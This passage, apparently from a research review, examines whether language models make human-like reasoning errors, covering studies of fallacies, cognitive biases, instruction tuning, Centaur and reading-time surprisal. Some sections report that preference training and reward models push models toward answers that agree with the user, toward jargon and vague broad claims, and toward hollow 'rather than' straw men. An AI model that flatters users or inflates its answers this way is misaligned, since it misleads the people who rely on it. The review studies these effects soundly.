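Straw men can also appear where nobody is summarising an opponent. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in natural language processing (NLP) papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, many of which probably had help from a language model. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used the phrase about twice per thousand words.

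Writers use "rather than" to reject an alternative, often a real one such as an older method. But researchers might also write that they tested a method on new data "rather than assuming that it works", which implies that other researchers made that assumption. This is a small hollow man, because it makes the work look careful by comparison with a mistake that nobody has defended.

Four people examined 121 such sentences from the 2026 papers. They counted a sentence as a straw man if it rejected something that no competent researcher in the field would seriously adopt or defend. They disagreed widely, with one person finding straw men in about 6% of the sentences they classified and another in 37%. The sample contained an unusually large share of sentences that had annoyed a reader, so these figures don't estimate how common straw men are in research papers in general.

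The comparison between annoying and acceptable sentences is more informative. The three people who had not chosen those labels did not know which sentences had annoyed the reader. On average, they classified 28% of the annoying sentences as straw men and 12% of the acceptable ones. This does not show that models write straw men, because it is unclear which of the sentences a language model wrote, and nobody classified the papers by GPT-6-sol in this way.

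Zamaraeva and colleagues also had GPT-6-sol rate how favourably each sentence presented what it rejected. It rated 42% of the sentences from 2019 as unfavourable, 55% of those from 2026 and 73% of those from papers it had written itself. Three of Anthropic's Claude models used the phrase much more often than people writing in 2019 did, but presented the rejected alternative no more harshly than the original papers. So language models can use the phrase often without disparaging what they reject.

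Summarising cannot explain these hollow men, because the model did not get the weak position by summarising a stronger one. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that "rather than" became common through training on people's preferences, though they have not tested whether such training produces straw men. Naming a crude claim and rejecting it is an easy way to sound careful, and a rater who sees a single answer will not notice how often the model does it. In two collections of human ratings, answers with "rather than" had 24% and 37% higher odds of being preferred, after allowing for length. In a separate experiment, mostly with models from 2023, models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using the phrase than models told to be helpful.

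The evidence from training does not support this suspicion. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. It used the phrase no more often after training on preferences than before, although its papers were short and contained few examples. If preferences are the cause, the habit probably depends on which ones a developer collects and how the developer trains on them.

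## Do more capable models make more human-like reasoning errors?

In a card game, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people wrongly say it does. John might have a queen and someone else a jack, while Sally happens to have a king as well. A formal theory predicts this mistake and many others like it, so researchers can count how often weaker and stronger models give the predicted wrong answer. The count is a fairly direct test of the last step in the five-step argument, that human-like errors will increase.

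### Mary's ace and Sally's king

The philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues developed the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning. It holds that people treat a statement containing "or" as a question with several possible answers, and treat whatever they learn next as the answer. In the card problem, they reason as follows.

1. The opening statement gives them two alternatives to keep in mind: Mary's ace with somebody's king, and John's queen with somebody's jack.
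2. They hear that Sally has a king. They keep the alternative that has the most in common with this news, which is the one that mentions a king, and drop the other.
3. Mary has an ace in the only alternative left, so they conclude that she has one.

The mistake is in the second step, because the alternative with John's queen leaves open whether anybody has a king. People could avoid the mistake by first asking of each alternative whether somebody has a king. They would then split John's alternative into a version with a king and a version without, and the version with a king would remain after the news about Sally. Koralus proved that somebody who asks enough such questions will draw only valid conclusions, but asking them takes effort.

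The shortcut usually works. Suppose Mary has a king if she has an ace, and she does have an ace. People consider two alternatives, one with an ace and a king and one without an ace. They drop the second and correctly conclude that Mary has a king. The same procedure also produces bad conclusions. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, therefore expected a system that learned to imitate sound everyday reasoning to pick up the fallacies too, even if almost all its examples were correct.

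The theory is only loosely related to the idea that summarising causes human errors. In both cases, people save effort by discarding something that later matters. But in this theory they discard a possibility, not a detail, and they can make the mistake with every statement still in front of them. Evidence about these fallacies is therefore more useful for judging whether capable models reason badly in human ways than for judging whether abstraction is the cause.

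### 38 models and 383 problems

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used software based on the theory to generate logic problems. The software randomly changed a few standard patterns of argument, for instance by adding an alternative or negating a statement. It kept problems for which the theory predicted a definite wrong answer, and the researchers ended up with 383.

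They then gave the problems unfamiliar subjects, such as alchemy and magical creatures, partly because familiar subjects can interfere with logical reasoning. People often accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, and earlier experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that an argument's content affects language models too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told that either moon 2 is visible to the naked eye or it is not, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Asked what, if anything, follows, it gave the answer the theory predicts, that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because the first statement is true whether or not moon 2 is visible, and the second is also true if only asteroid B is visible.

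Richardson and colleagues gave the problems to 38 models and calculated what share of each model's wrong answers matched the predicted fallacy. Their main measure of capability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings tended to have a higher share of predicted fallacies among their wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.360. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 2.7% of the time (p = 0.0265). The correlation was 0.489 when they replaced the ratings with estimated training compute, which was available for 19 of the models.

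The relationship is modest, with ratings accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the share of fallacies. Ratings did not predict the percentage of problems a model got right, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. They also had no statistically significant relationship with how often a model committed fallacies overall.

The theory also predicts that the order of the statements matters. Someone who first hears that Sally has a king doesn't yet have a question for this to answer, so they should be less likely to make the mistake. Experiments have confirmed that order affects people's reasoning. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the statements, models gave correct answers in place of 20% to 88% of their fallacies, depending on the model. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

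However, a model that answers inconsistently would also correct some mistakes if it tried again with the statements in the same order, and the researchers do not report testing this. In their example, the subject changed along with the order, from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. That problem also has the same form as the one about the moon and the asteroid, for which the theory predicts the same wrong answer in either order, so the theory cannot explain why reversing the order helped.

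### Can the share rise without more fallacies?

Suppose a weak model gets 300 problems wrong and 60 of its mistakes are predicted fallacies. A stronger model gets 150 wrong, and 60 of those mistakes are also predicted fallacies. The share of mistakes that are fallacies doubles from 20% to 40%, but only because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

That is a good reason not to assume that a rising share of fallacies among mistakes means a rising number of fallacies. But it does not fully explain these results, because the stronger models made about as many mistakes as the weaker ones, so a growing share of fallacies should tend to mean a growing number too. The models may have differed too much for this trend to be significant.

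The fallacy counts here are rough reconstructions from the statistics for the reversal experiment. Mistral 7B v0.1, the lowest-rated model, made about 6 fallacies, and ChatGPT-4o, the highest-rated, made about 65. The higher-rated half of the models averaged about 70 and the lower-rated half about 45. But models with similar ratings differed widely, and some of the stronger ones made few fallacies. Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 110, GPT-4.5 about 25 and o1-mini, a reasoning model, only two.

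The scoring may also help explain why stronger models did no better. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it followed logically from the statements, which seems to include the answer that nothing follows. A model could score well by giving cautious answers, and a more capable model that attempted informative ones could score worse. The software also kept only problems for which the theory predicted a mistake, so capability might matter more on ordinary logic problems.

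Another reason for caution about the main result is that no people solved these problems, so the "human" answer is the theory's prediction. Some problems had five statements about imaginary materials such as darkonium and voidite, and many people would probably have given a different wrong answer or given up. Richardson and colleagues also noticed that models often fixated on whatever the problem mentioned more than once. A model that only repeated those things would commit many of the predicted fallacies without weighing any alternatives. The researchers do not claim that people and models reach these answers in the same way.

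The correlation is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the 38 models are not independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made 22 of them, and models from the same company often have similar training. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens to think, and the prompts shown in the paper told the model to answer immediately. The results may therefore describe quick answers better than careful ones.

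### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The idea that better models make more human-like mistakes predates this study. In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave 61 problems to three generations of OpenAI's models. Many of the problems were variants of ones that people often get wrong, including a simpler version of the card problem. The table shows the results when the models had to come up with their own answers. The last row is the remainder after the other two.

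| Answer | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Predicted fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Other wrong answer | 26% | 19% | 2% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-3 but committed nearly twice as many of the fallacies predicted. Those fallacies made up about 41% of GPT-3's wrong answers and 94% of GPT-4's. In this comparison, both increases are consistent with the claim.

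The rise in fallacies depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they stated the fallacious conclusion and asked whether it followed, GPT-3 accepted it 18% of the time and GPT-4 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was better at rejecting a fallacious conclusion than at avoiding one when it drew its own, so having the model check its conclusions in a second step might have removed some of the fallacies.

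Three models from one company is a very small sample, and Koralus, who helped develop the theory, is an author of both studies. Another study from the same year, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), found that human-like errors rose and then fell steeply as models became more capable. It tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, after how many days is the cave half full? Many people answer 30, but the right answer is 59.

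The table gives results for 150 such puzzles. As before, the last column is the remainder.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models often misunderstood the puzzle altogether, so they rarely gave the tempting answer. Models before GPT-3-curie gave it less than 5% of the time. GPT-3-davinci-003 understood the puzzle well enough to make the mistake and made it more often than people did, while ChatGPT-4 never made it. Researchers who tested only the models up to GPT-3-davinci-003 would have concluded that capability makes models more prone to human error. Right-colour mistakes in the experiment with cartoon aliens can also rise and then fall as models become more capable.

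The results were similar for questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72% of these questions. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly.

ChatGPT may have done better partly because it had seen similar puzzles in training. The researchers wrote new versions, but they kept the trick in each type, and the originals are famous. They also found that GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on puzzles like the one about the bats rose from 12% to 92% after it saw seven solved examples. A model can therefore stop making a human-like error by learning one type of puzzle, without getting better at reasoning in general. That could explain why GPT-4 avoided these traps but still committed so many of the fallacies that Koralus and Wang-Maścianica looked for.

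### Eight biases in 45 models

In a much larger study, bias generally decreased with model size. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and overattribution (explaining people's behaviour too much by their character and too little by circumstances). They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, generated many versions of each and analysed more than 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% (o4-mini) to 57.3% (Qwen2.5-0.5B).

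The table compares models from a single family, Qwen2.5. It shows how often they gave biased answers, first on average across the eight biases and then for representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type.

| Size (billions of weights) | All eight biases | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
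| 3 | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| 14 | 33.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 | 30.6% | 59.9% |
| 72 | 30.6% | 59.5% |

On average, the largest models were biased about half as often as the smallest, though the improvement stopped at 32 billion weights. Knipper and colleagues found a similar levelling off across the models as a whole. If human-like errors generally increased with capability, the average rate of bias should have risen.

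Representativeness is the exception, as it did not improve with size in the Qwen2.5 models or improve steadily in the Llama or Gemma models. This matters because it is probably the closest of the eight biases to relying on gist. Someone who judges by resemblance ignores the particular case and goes by what such cases are usually like.

But some of these "biased" answers may be reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, there are two people, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. The researchers consider each equally likely to be the therapist, so they count a model as biased if it picks the smartly dressed one. Clothes do carry information about people's jobs, though, and anyone who had to bet would do well to consider them. A model that knows more about the world might make more of these guesses and be right more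 often. If these guesses are a mistake, it is because the model could have answered "it could be either".

The study also had no human participants, so it measures how often models give biased answers, not how closely they resemble people. Larger models may do better partly because they understand the questions better. A model that chose at random would sometimes pick the biased option. Random answers can also hide a bias, as when a child who guesses on framing problems looks immune to framing. The researchers' software also had to infer each model's choice from the wording of its answer, which is probably harder when a small model gives a rambling one.

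More detailed prompts reduced most biases, but models became more prone to overattribution when the prompt restated the question with some background. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the additional text drew attention to the misleading part of the scenario. Giving a model more information does not always make it less biased, since some of that information may be the source of the bias.

### Does longer reasoning help?

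If quick answers cause human-like errors, models that reason for longer should make fewer of them. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra on the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, it gave that answer 29% of the time, down from 80%. Correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because the model made other mistakes as it tried to work through the problems, and these rose from 15% to 43%. Its errors became less human-like as it reasoned more, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

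ChatGPT-4 did almost as well on these puzzles without writing out its reasoning. When the researchers told it not to, its accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of tempting but wrong answers rose from zero to 10%.

The comparison by Knipper and colleagues suggests that training a model to reason can reduce bias, but not reliably. They concluded that reasoning models clearly resisted framing better but improved less on other biases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed less of all eight biases than Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer. It gave biased answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. But an earlier preview version of QwQ-32B gave them 28.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the ordinary model.

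Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried to vary the amount of reasoning directly. The experiment used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came in a neutral version and a version with something that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number or a different description of the same outcomes. Seven models chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times for each version. The bias score was

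(average choice in the biased version − average choice in the neutral version) ÷ (number of options − 1),

with the sign adjusted so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.2 is a shift of two options in the human direction and −0.2 is a shift of two options the other way.

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. Their bias scores, ignoring the direction of the shifts, were 0.031 higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

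The models' reasoning varied less in length than Kraishan had intended, because the token limits had little effect on how much most of them reasoned. The limits were 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used an average of only 116 to 118 tokens whichever limit applied. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more as the limit rose, but averaged only 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about models that think for tens of thousands of tokens.

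Only one of the six biases, anchoring, went in the same direction as in people. Every model's estimates moved towards an irrelevant number, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 options on the longer scale. Framing shifted every model the opposite way from people, with an average score of −0.336. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it) and confirmation bias were also reversed in all seven models. But with only five scenarios for each bias, Kraishan could be confident of the reversal only for framing.

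A model with a reversed bias is still biased, because an irrelevant change in wording still alters its answer. With more reasoning, scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction. Models may reverse the bias because training has taught them to avoid well-known human errors and they overcorrect. However, the team that created the scenarios had found errors in the human direction when testing an earlier group of models. Kraishan could not establish whether newer models, the choice of scenarios or the scoring explains the difference, so the reversals need confirmation.

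Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering seemed to reduce anchoring, but only by 0.015, less than a tenth of the original bias. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios, though the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The instruction was easy to add and may be worth testing on more scenarios.

These results are compatible with those from the grid puzzles, where a model that did more reasoning oversimplified less. In a grid puzzle, as in the one about the bats, a model can check a proposed answer against the information it has. It usually can't do this with a manager's estimate, and it can write several hundred tokens about the estimate without finding any sign that the irrelevant number has influenced it. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning will remove the human-like errors that a model can detect and leave many of the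 others.

### Mistakes that people would not make

Even models that make some human errors can avoid others much more often than people do. One of the best-known reasoning problems uses four cards showing E, C, 4 and 5, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an E has a 4 on the back. The answer is E and 5, since an E on the back of the 5 would break the rule, but most people forget the 5.

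*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did significantly better than people on a problem of this type in English, Hebrew and Russian, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But the models made human-like errors when judging how common certain words are, and the language of the question affected the results. If a model makes an error in one language and not in another, its general capability is unlikely to fully explain the error. The card problem is also famous enough that the models may have learned its solution.

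Models also get some questions wrong that almost everyone would get right. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another, which also appears in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of the 18 models the researchers tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

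The five models were less reliable, averaging 85.8%, when they had to answer a question correctly several times and also get close variations of it right. A model that makes random slips on 3% of its attempts would get four in a row right about 89% of the time, so many of the failures may be occasional slips rather than fixed gaps in ability. That would give some support to Schneier and Sanders's prediction that AI mistakes would be scattered, although the mistakes did cluster by subject, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception.

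Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model misreads the colour of a letter, the mistake comes before the reasoning starts, so more reasoning will not correct it.

The exam doesn't measure what proportion of a model's errors are unlike human ones. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer from a leading model would be surprising, so human-like errors had little chance of appearing. But the most capable models still make errors on the exam that the claim would not predict. These errors may not last, since Google reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. If developers remove them faster than human-like errors, the human-like ones will make up a growing share of the total, even as both kinds become rarer.

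## Where do human-like errors come from, and would more human-like AI have more of them?

Whether human-like errors will fade as models improve depends on what causes them. Suppose a model summarises a drug trial as "the drug works". It may have learned to overgeneralise from people who write about medicine. It may have lacked the capacity to retain the dose and the type of patient, as a person with a poor memory would. Or the people who rated its answers may have preferred confident ones, so training rewarded overstatement.

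| Explanation | Where the error should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Models copy errors from human text | In models trained on text that contains the error | Different training text |
| Limits that people also face force the errors | In any system with a tight enough limit, even one that has seen no human text | More time, memory or computation |
| Raters reward the errors | In models trained on people's ratings | Different raters or a different way of using their ratings |

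The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly attributes cognitive biases in models to the training text, the model's design and human feedback. Causes can also combine. For example, a person short of time might take a shortcut and write down the result. A model with plenty of time could then learn the shortcut from that text, copying an error that a human limit originally caused.

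At least one resemblance fits the second explanation. Salvatore and colleagues found a human-like memory curve in small models they had trained only on lists of random nouns, so the models could not have copied it. The evidence on reasoning errors comes mostly from comparing models at different stages of training.

### Before and after instruction tuning

A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings as well. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models before and after this further training.

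One test measured the certainty effect. The model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble is worth more on average both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the share of answers that pick the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that pick it when it is only a 25% chance. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction.

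The researchers also tested for belief bias, which makes people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Another test was for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the other two more attractive. The table shows the scores for three of OpenAI's models.

| Bias | GPT-3, text only | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning and ratings |
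|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Decoy next to the expensive option | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Decoy next to the cheap option | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were nearly absent in the original model but strong in the final one. Most of the belief bias appeared with instruction tuning, while the certainty effect grew most between the last two models. Two other families, T5 and Mistral, also showed more of both biases after instruction tuning, but their results for the decoy effect were mixed.

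This is weaker evidence against copying from the original training text than it first appears. Random answers can hide a bias, so the original GPT-3 may have looked unbiased only because it was bad at the task. The researchers also had to test the two kinds of model differently, comparing the probabilities that the original models gave to each possible answer but using the tuned models' written answers.

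### Swapping the instruction data

A later experiment, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), addressed the question more directly. It used two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had opposite biases after their usual instruction tuning. OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias with valid arguments, while T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50.

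The researchers then tuned each model on the other's instruction data and, for comparison, on its own. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, because chance alone can shift a bias score. Swapping the instruction data should swap the models' biases if that data causes them, but each model should keep its biases if they come from its earlier training on text.

The biases mostly stayed with the original model when the instruction data was swapped. Where OLMo and T5 had differed, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores after the swap and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. The researchers also scored every version on 32 biases and checked which versions had similar profiles. One measure they used was the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for groups that shared an original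 model, 0.028 for groups that shared instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups.

So the original model mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped heavily. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

The result does not prove that models copy their biases from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from, and the swap cannot separate the effects of the two. A cleaner experiment would train one design on several collections of text and then tune every version in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive. Their instruction data also contained example answers, not ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about what raters reward.

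Both models learned from human text and both have limited capacity, yet after tuning, one tended in the human direction on the certainty effect and the other in the opposite direction. These shared features can't explain the difference, so the explanation must involve something more specific, such as which texts a model learned from or how its design handles them.

### Copying an error that comes with a warning

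Text about human errors often says that they are errors, so a careful reader would learn to avoid them. But *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes learned to make them instead.

In one experiment, the prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and gave examples of people's preferences, such as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other with equal chances. They chose the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people preferred, but this tendency was weaker when it cost them more.

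That might be reasonable, since people may have a good reason to like Tenits. So Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the examples, telling the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Because 12 is more than 11, this choice gives no sign that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits. They seem to have copied the direction of the human choice without accounting for the reason behind it.

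The researchers also gave the models summaries of three scientific reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the text they were given described it as a bias.

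However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this may have come from following that instruction. The models were also copying from the prompt, which is different from copying from training text. In Kraishan's experiment, which included no such reports, all seven models showed the reverse of loss aversion. Still, a warning in the text evidently does not guarantee that a model will avoid the error, and models are trained on a great deal of psychology.

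### What do raters reward?

Peters and Chin-Yee suspected that raters prefer confident statements that apply widely. If models leave out qualifications such as doses and patient groups, it is probably not because raters prefer short answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people were slightly more likely to choose the longer of two answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on ratings greatly amplifies a slight preference of this kind.

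The claim that raters reward confidence is more plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for assertive wording among the biases of reward models, which are programs that developers train on people's ratings to score a model's answers automatically, but this does not show how much raters themselves care about confidence. There is better evidence that they reward agreement. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of whether people prefer it.

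Reward models can also fail to match people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague answers, such as those full of broad claims with few specifics, much more than people did. This may contribute to overgeneralised summaries, because training could push a model towards broad claims that no rater wanted. The resulting error would look human but would come from the mismatch between the reward model and human preferences. *CogBias* (2026) likewise treats some biases that arise from training on feedback as having no direct human counterpart.

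Where raters do make reasoning errors, training can pass them on. In a famous problem, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on such judgements learns the error and passes it on. The paper proposes giving less weight to ratings that are likely to be biased, and reports that this works even when a large share of the ratings are biased. That supports the prediction in the table, although the data came from problems designed to bring out biases, and ordinary ratings may contain far fewer of them.

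The explanations are also hard to separate in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Training would then reward an error caused by a human limit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models also inherit preferences from the text-trained models they are built on. That finding concerns values, not reasoning, but it means what looks like a rater's preference may have come from text.

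### Pharaohs and space probes

The explanation from shared limits holds only if machines have the limits that shape human thought, and Griffiths argued that they mostly don't. People have well under a million hours to learn everything they will ever know, and one brain of fixed capacity to learn it with. They also can't copy what they know directly into another person's brain, so they need language and teaching.

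Machines can escape each of these limits. GPT-3, for example, learned from more than 400 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person over 5,000 years to say without a break. Engineers can also give a machine more processors and copy what one machine has learned straight into another.

Griffiths used the Rubik's cube to show how such limits shape a solution. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. Fast human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. These solvers divide the problem into stages, such as completing one side, and memorise sequences of moves that work in many positions. People need this abstraction because they cannot memorise the table, but abstraction would only lengthen the solution for a machine that can store the table.

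But machines have limits too, since computation costs money, users dislike waiting, and a context window has a fixed size. Griffiths accepted part of this objection. He noted that a machine may have to decide quickly or learn a new user's habits from a few examples, and that a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would face all three human limits at once. An AI agent that has to summarise its own work faces a milder form of the same problem, and agents do lose instructions when they summarise.

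But engineers can raise an AI's budget by paying for more computation or saving the full text outside the context window, whereas people can't add capacity to their brains. If limits cause an error, it should become rarer when developers give each task more resources. In the grid puzzles, for example, a model that reasoned for longer oversimplified less. The error may return when developers use the extra capacity for larger tasks.

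Even with the same capacity limits as people, an AI would not necessarily make the same errors. Two systems with equal capacity can lose different information if they weigh mistakes differently, as in the drug trials example. The Compactor, which gave models only four slots for their notes, often brought their scores close to people's without reproducing people's mistakes.

### Ten million human choices

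One way to find out whether a more human-like AI would make more of these errors is to train a model on human behaviour, including the mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They called the resulting model Centaur. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

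Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. Its average score was equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur also did better than Llama on types of experiment missing from its training. On logic questions like those in a law school entrance test, the equivalent probability was about 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama.

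After Centaur learned to predict human choices, its performance on standard tests of language models held steady and in some cases improved. A model can apparently learn how people go wrong without making the same mistakes whenever it answers a question.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting people is also easier than behaving like them. Suppose somebody chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 turns and the right one after that, and the person switches from left to right once, on turn 56. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But if the program starts on the left machine and plays by itself, it will never switch.

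Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this by itself. It switched less clearly than a simple learning program did, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted the learning program's choices less accurately than Centaur did, but its own behaviour was more like the program's. These comparisons used simulated choices, though Centaur also differed from real people in another game with two slot machines. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour in that game, but the two groups analysed it differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

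The most relevant result comes from a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Players have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur made substantially more of both errors than people did. So a model trained on human choices can make too many human-like errors, which a developer who wanted a realistic imitation would count as a failure.

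Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar answers cannot show whether similar thinking produced them. Studdiford and Lupyan found that human-like answers can depend on familiar content rather than the structure of a problem, which suggests that this worry is practical as well as philosophical.

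Researchers also compare what happens inside models and people, or try to make the two more alike, as *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) does for vision. Centaur shows that a model can resemble people internally without always behaving like them. After it was trained on human choices, its internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, both when they made choices in a game and when they read sentences, although it hadn't been trained to do so. But Centaur also sometimes kept choosing a slot machine that had stopped paying out.

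### Elvis Presley's birthplace

Reading offers a way to follow human resemblance as models grow. People read a word more slowly when they did not expect it, and a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Researchers turn this probability into surprisal, which is

surprisal = −log₂(probability).

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits. If a model's word probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisal values should predict how long people spend reading each word.

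For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted people's reading times better, but this relationship later reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 125 million to 66 billion weights. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fit the reading times worse than the next smaller one.

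Training on more text has a similar effect. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that most models predicted human reading times best after training on about two billion words or pieces of words. With further training, the models' expectations became less like people's. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words. Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many.

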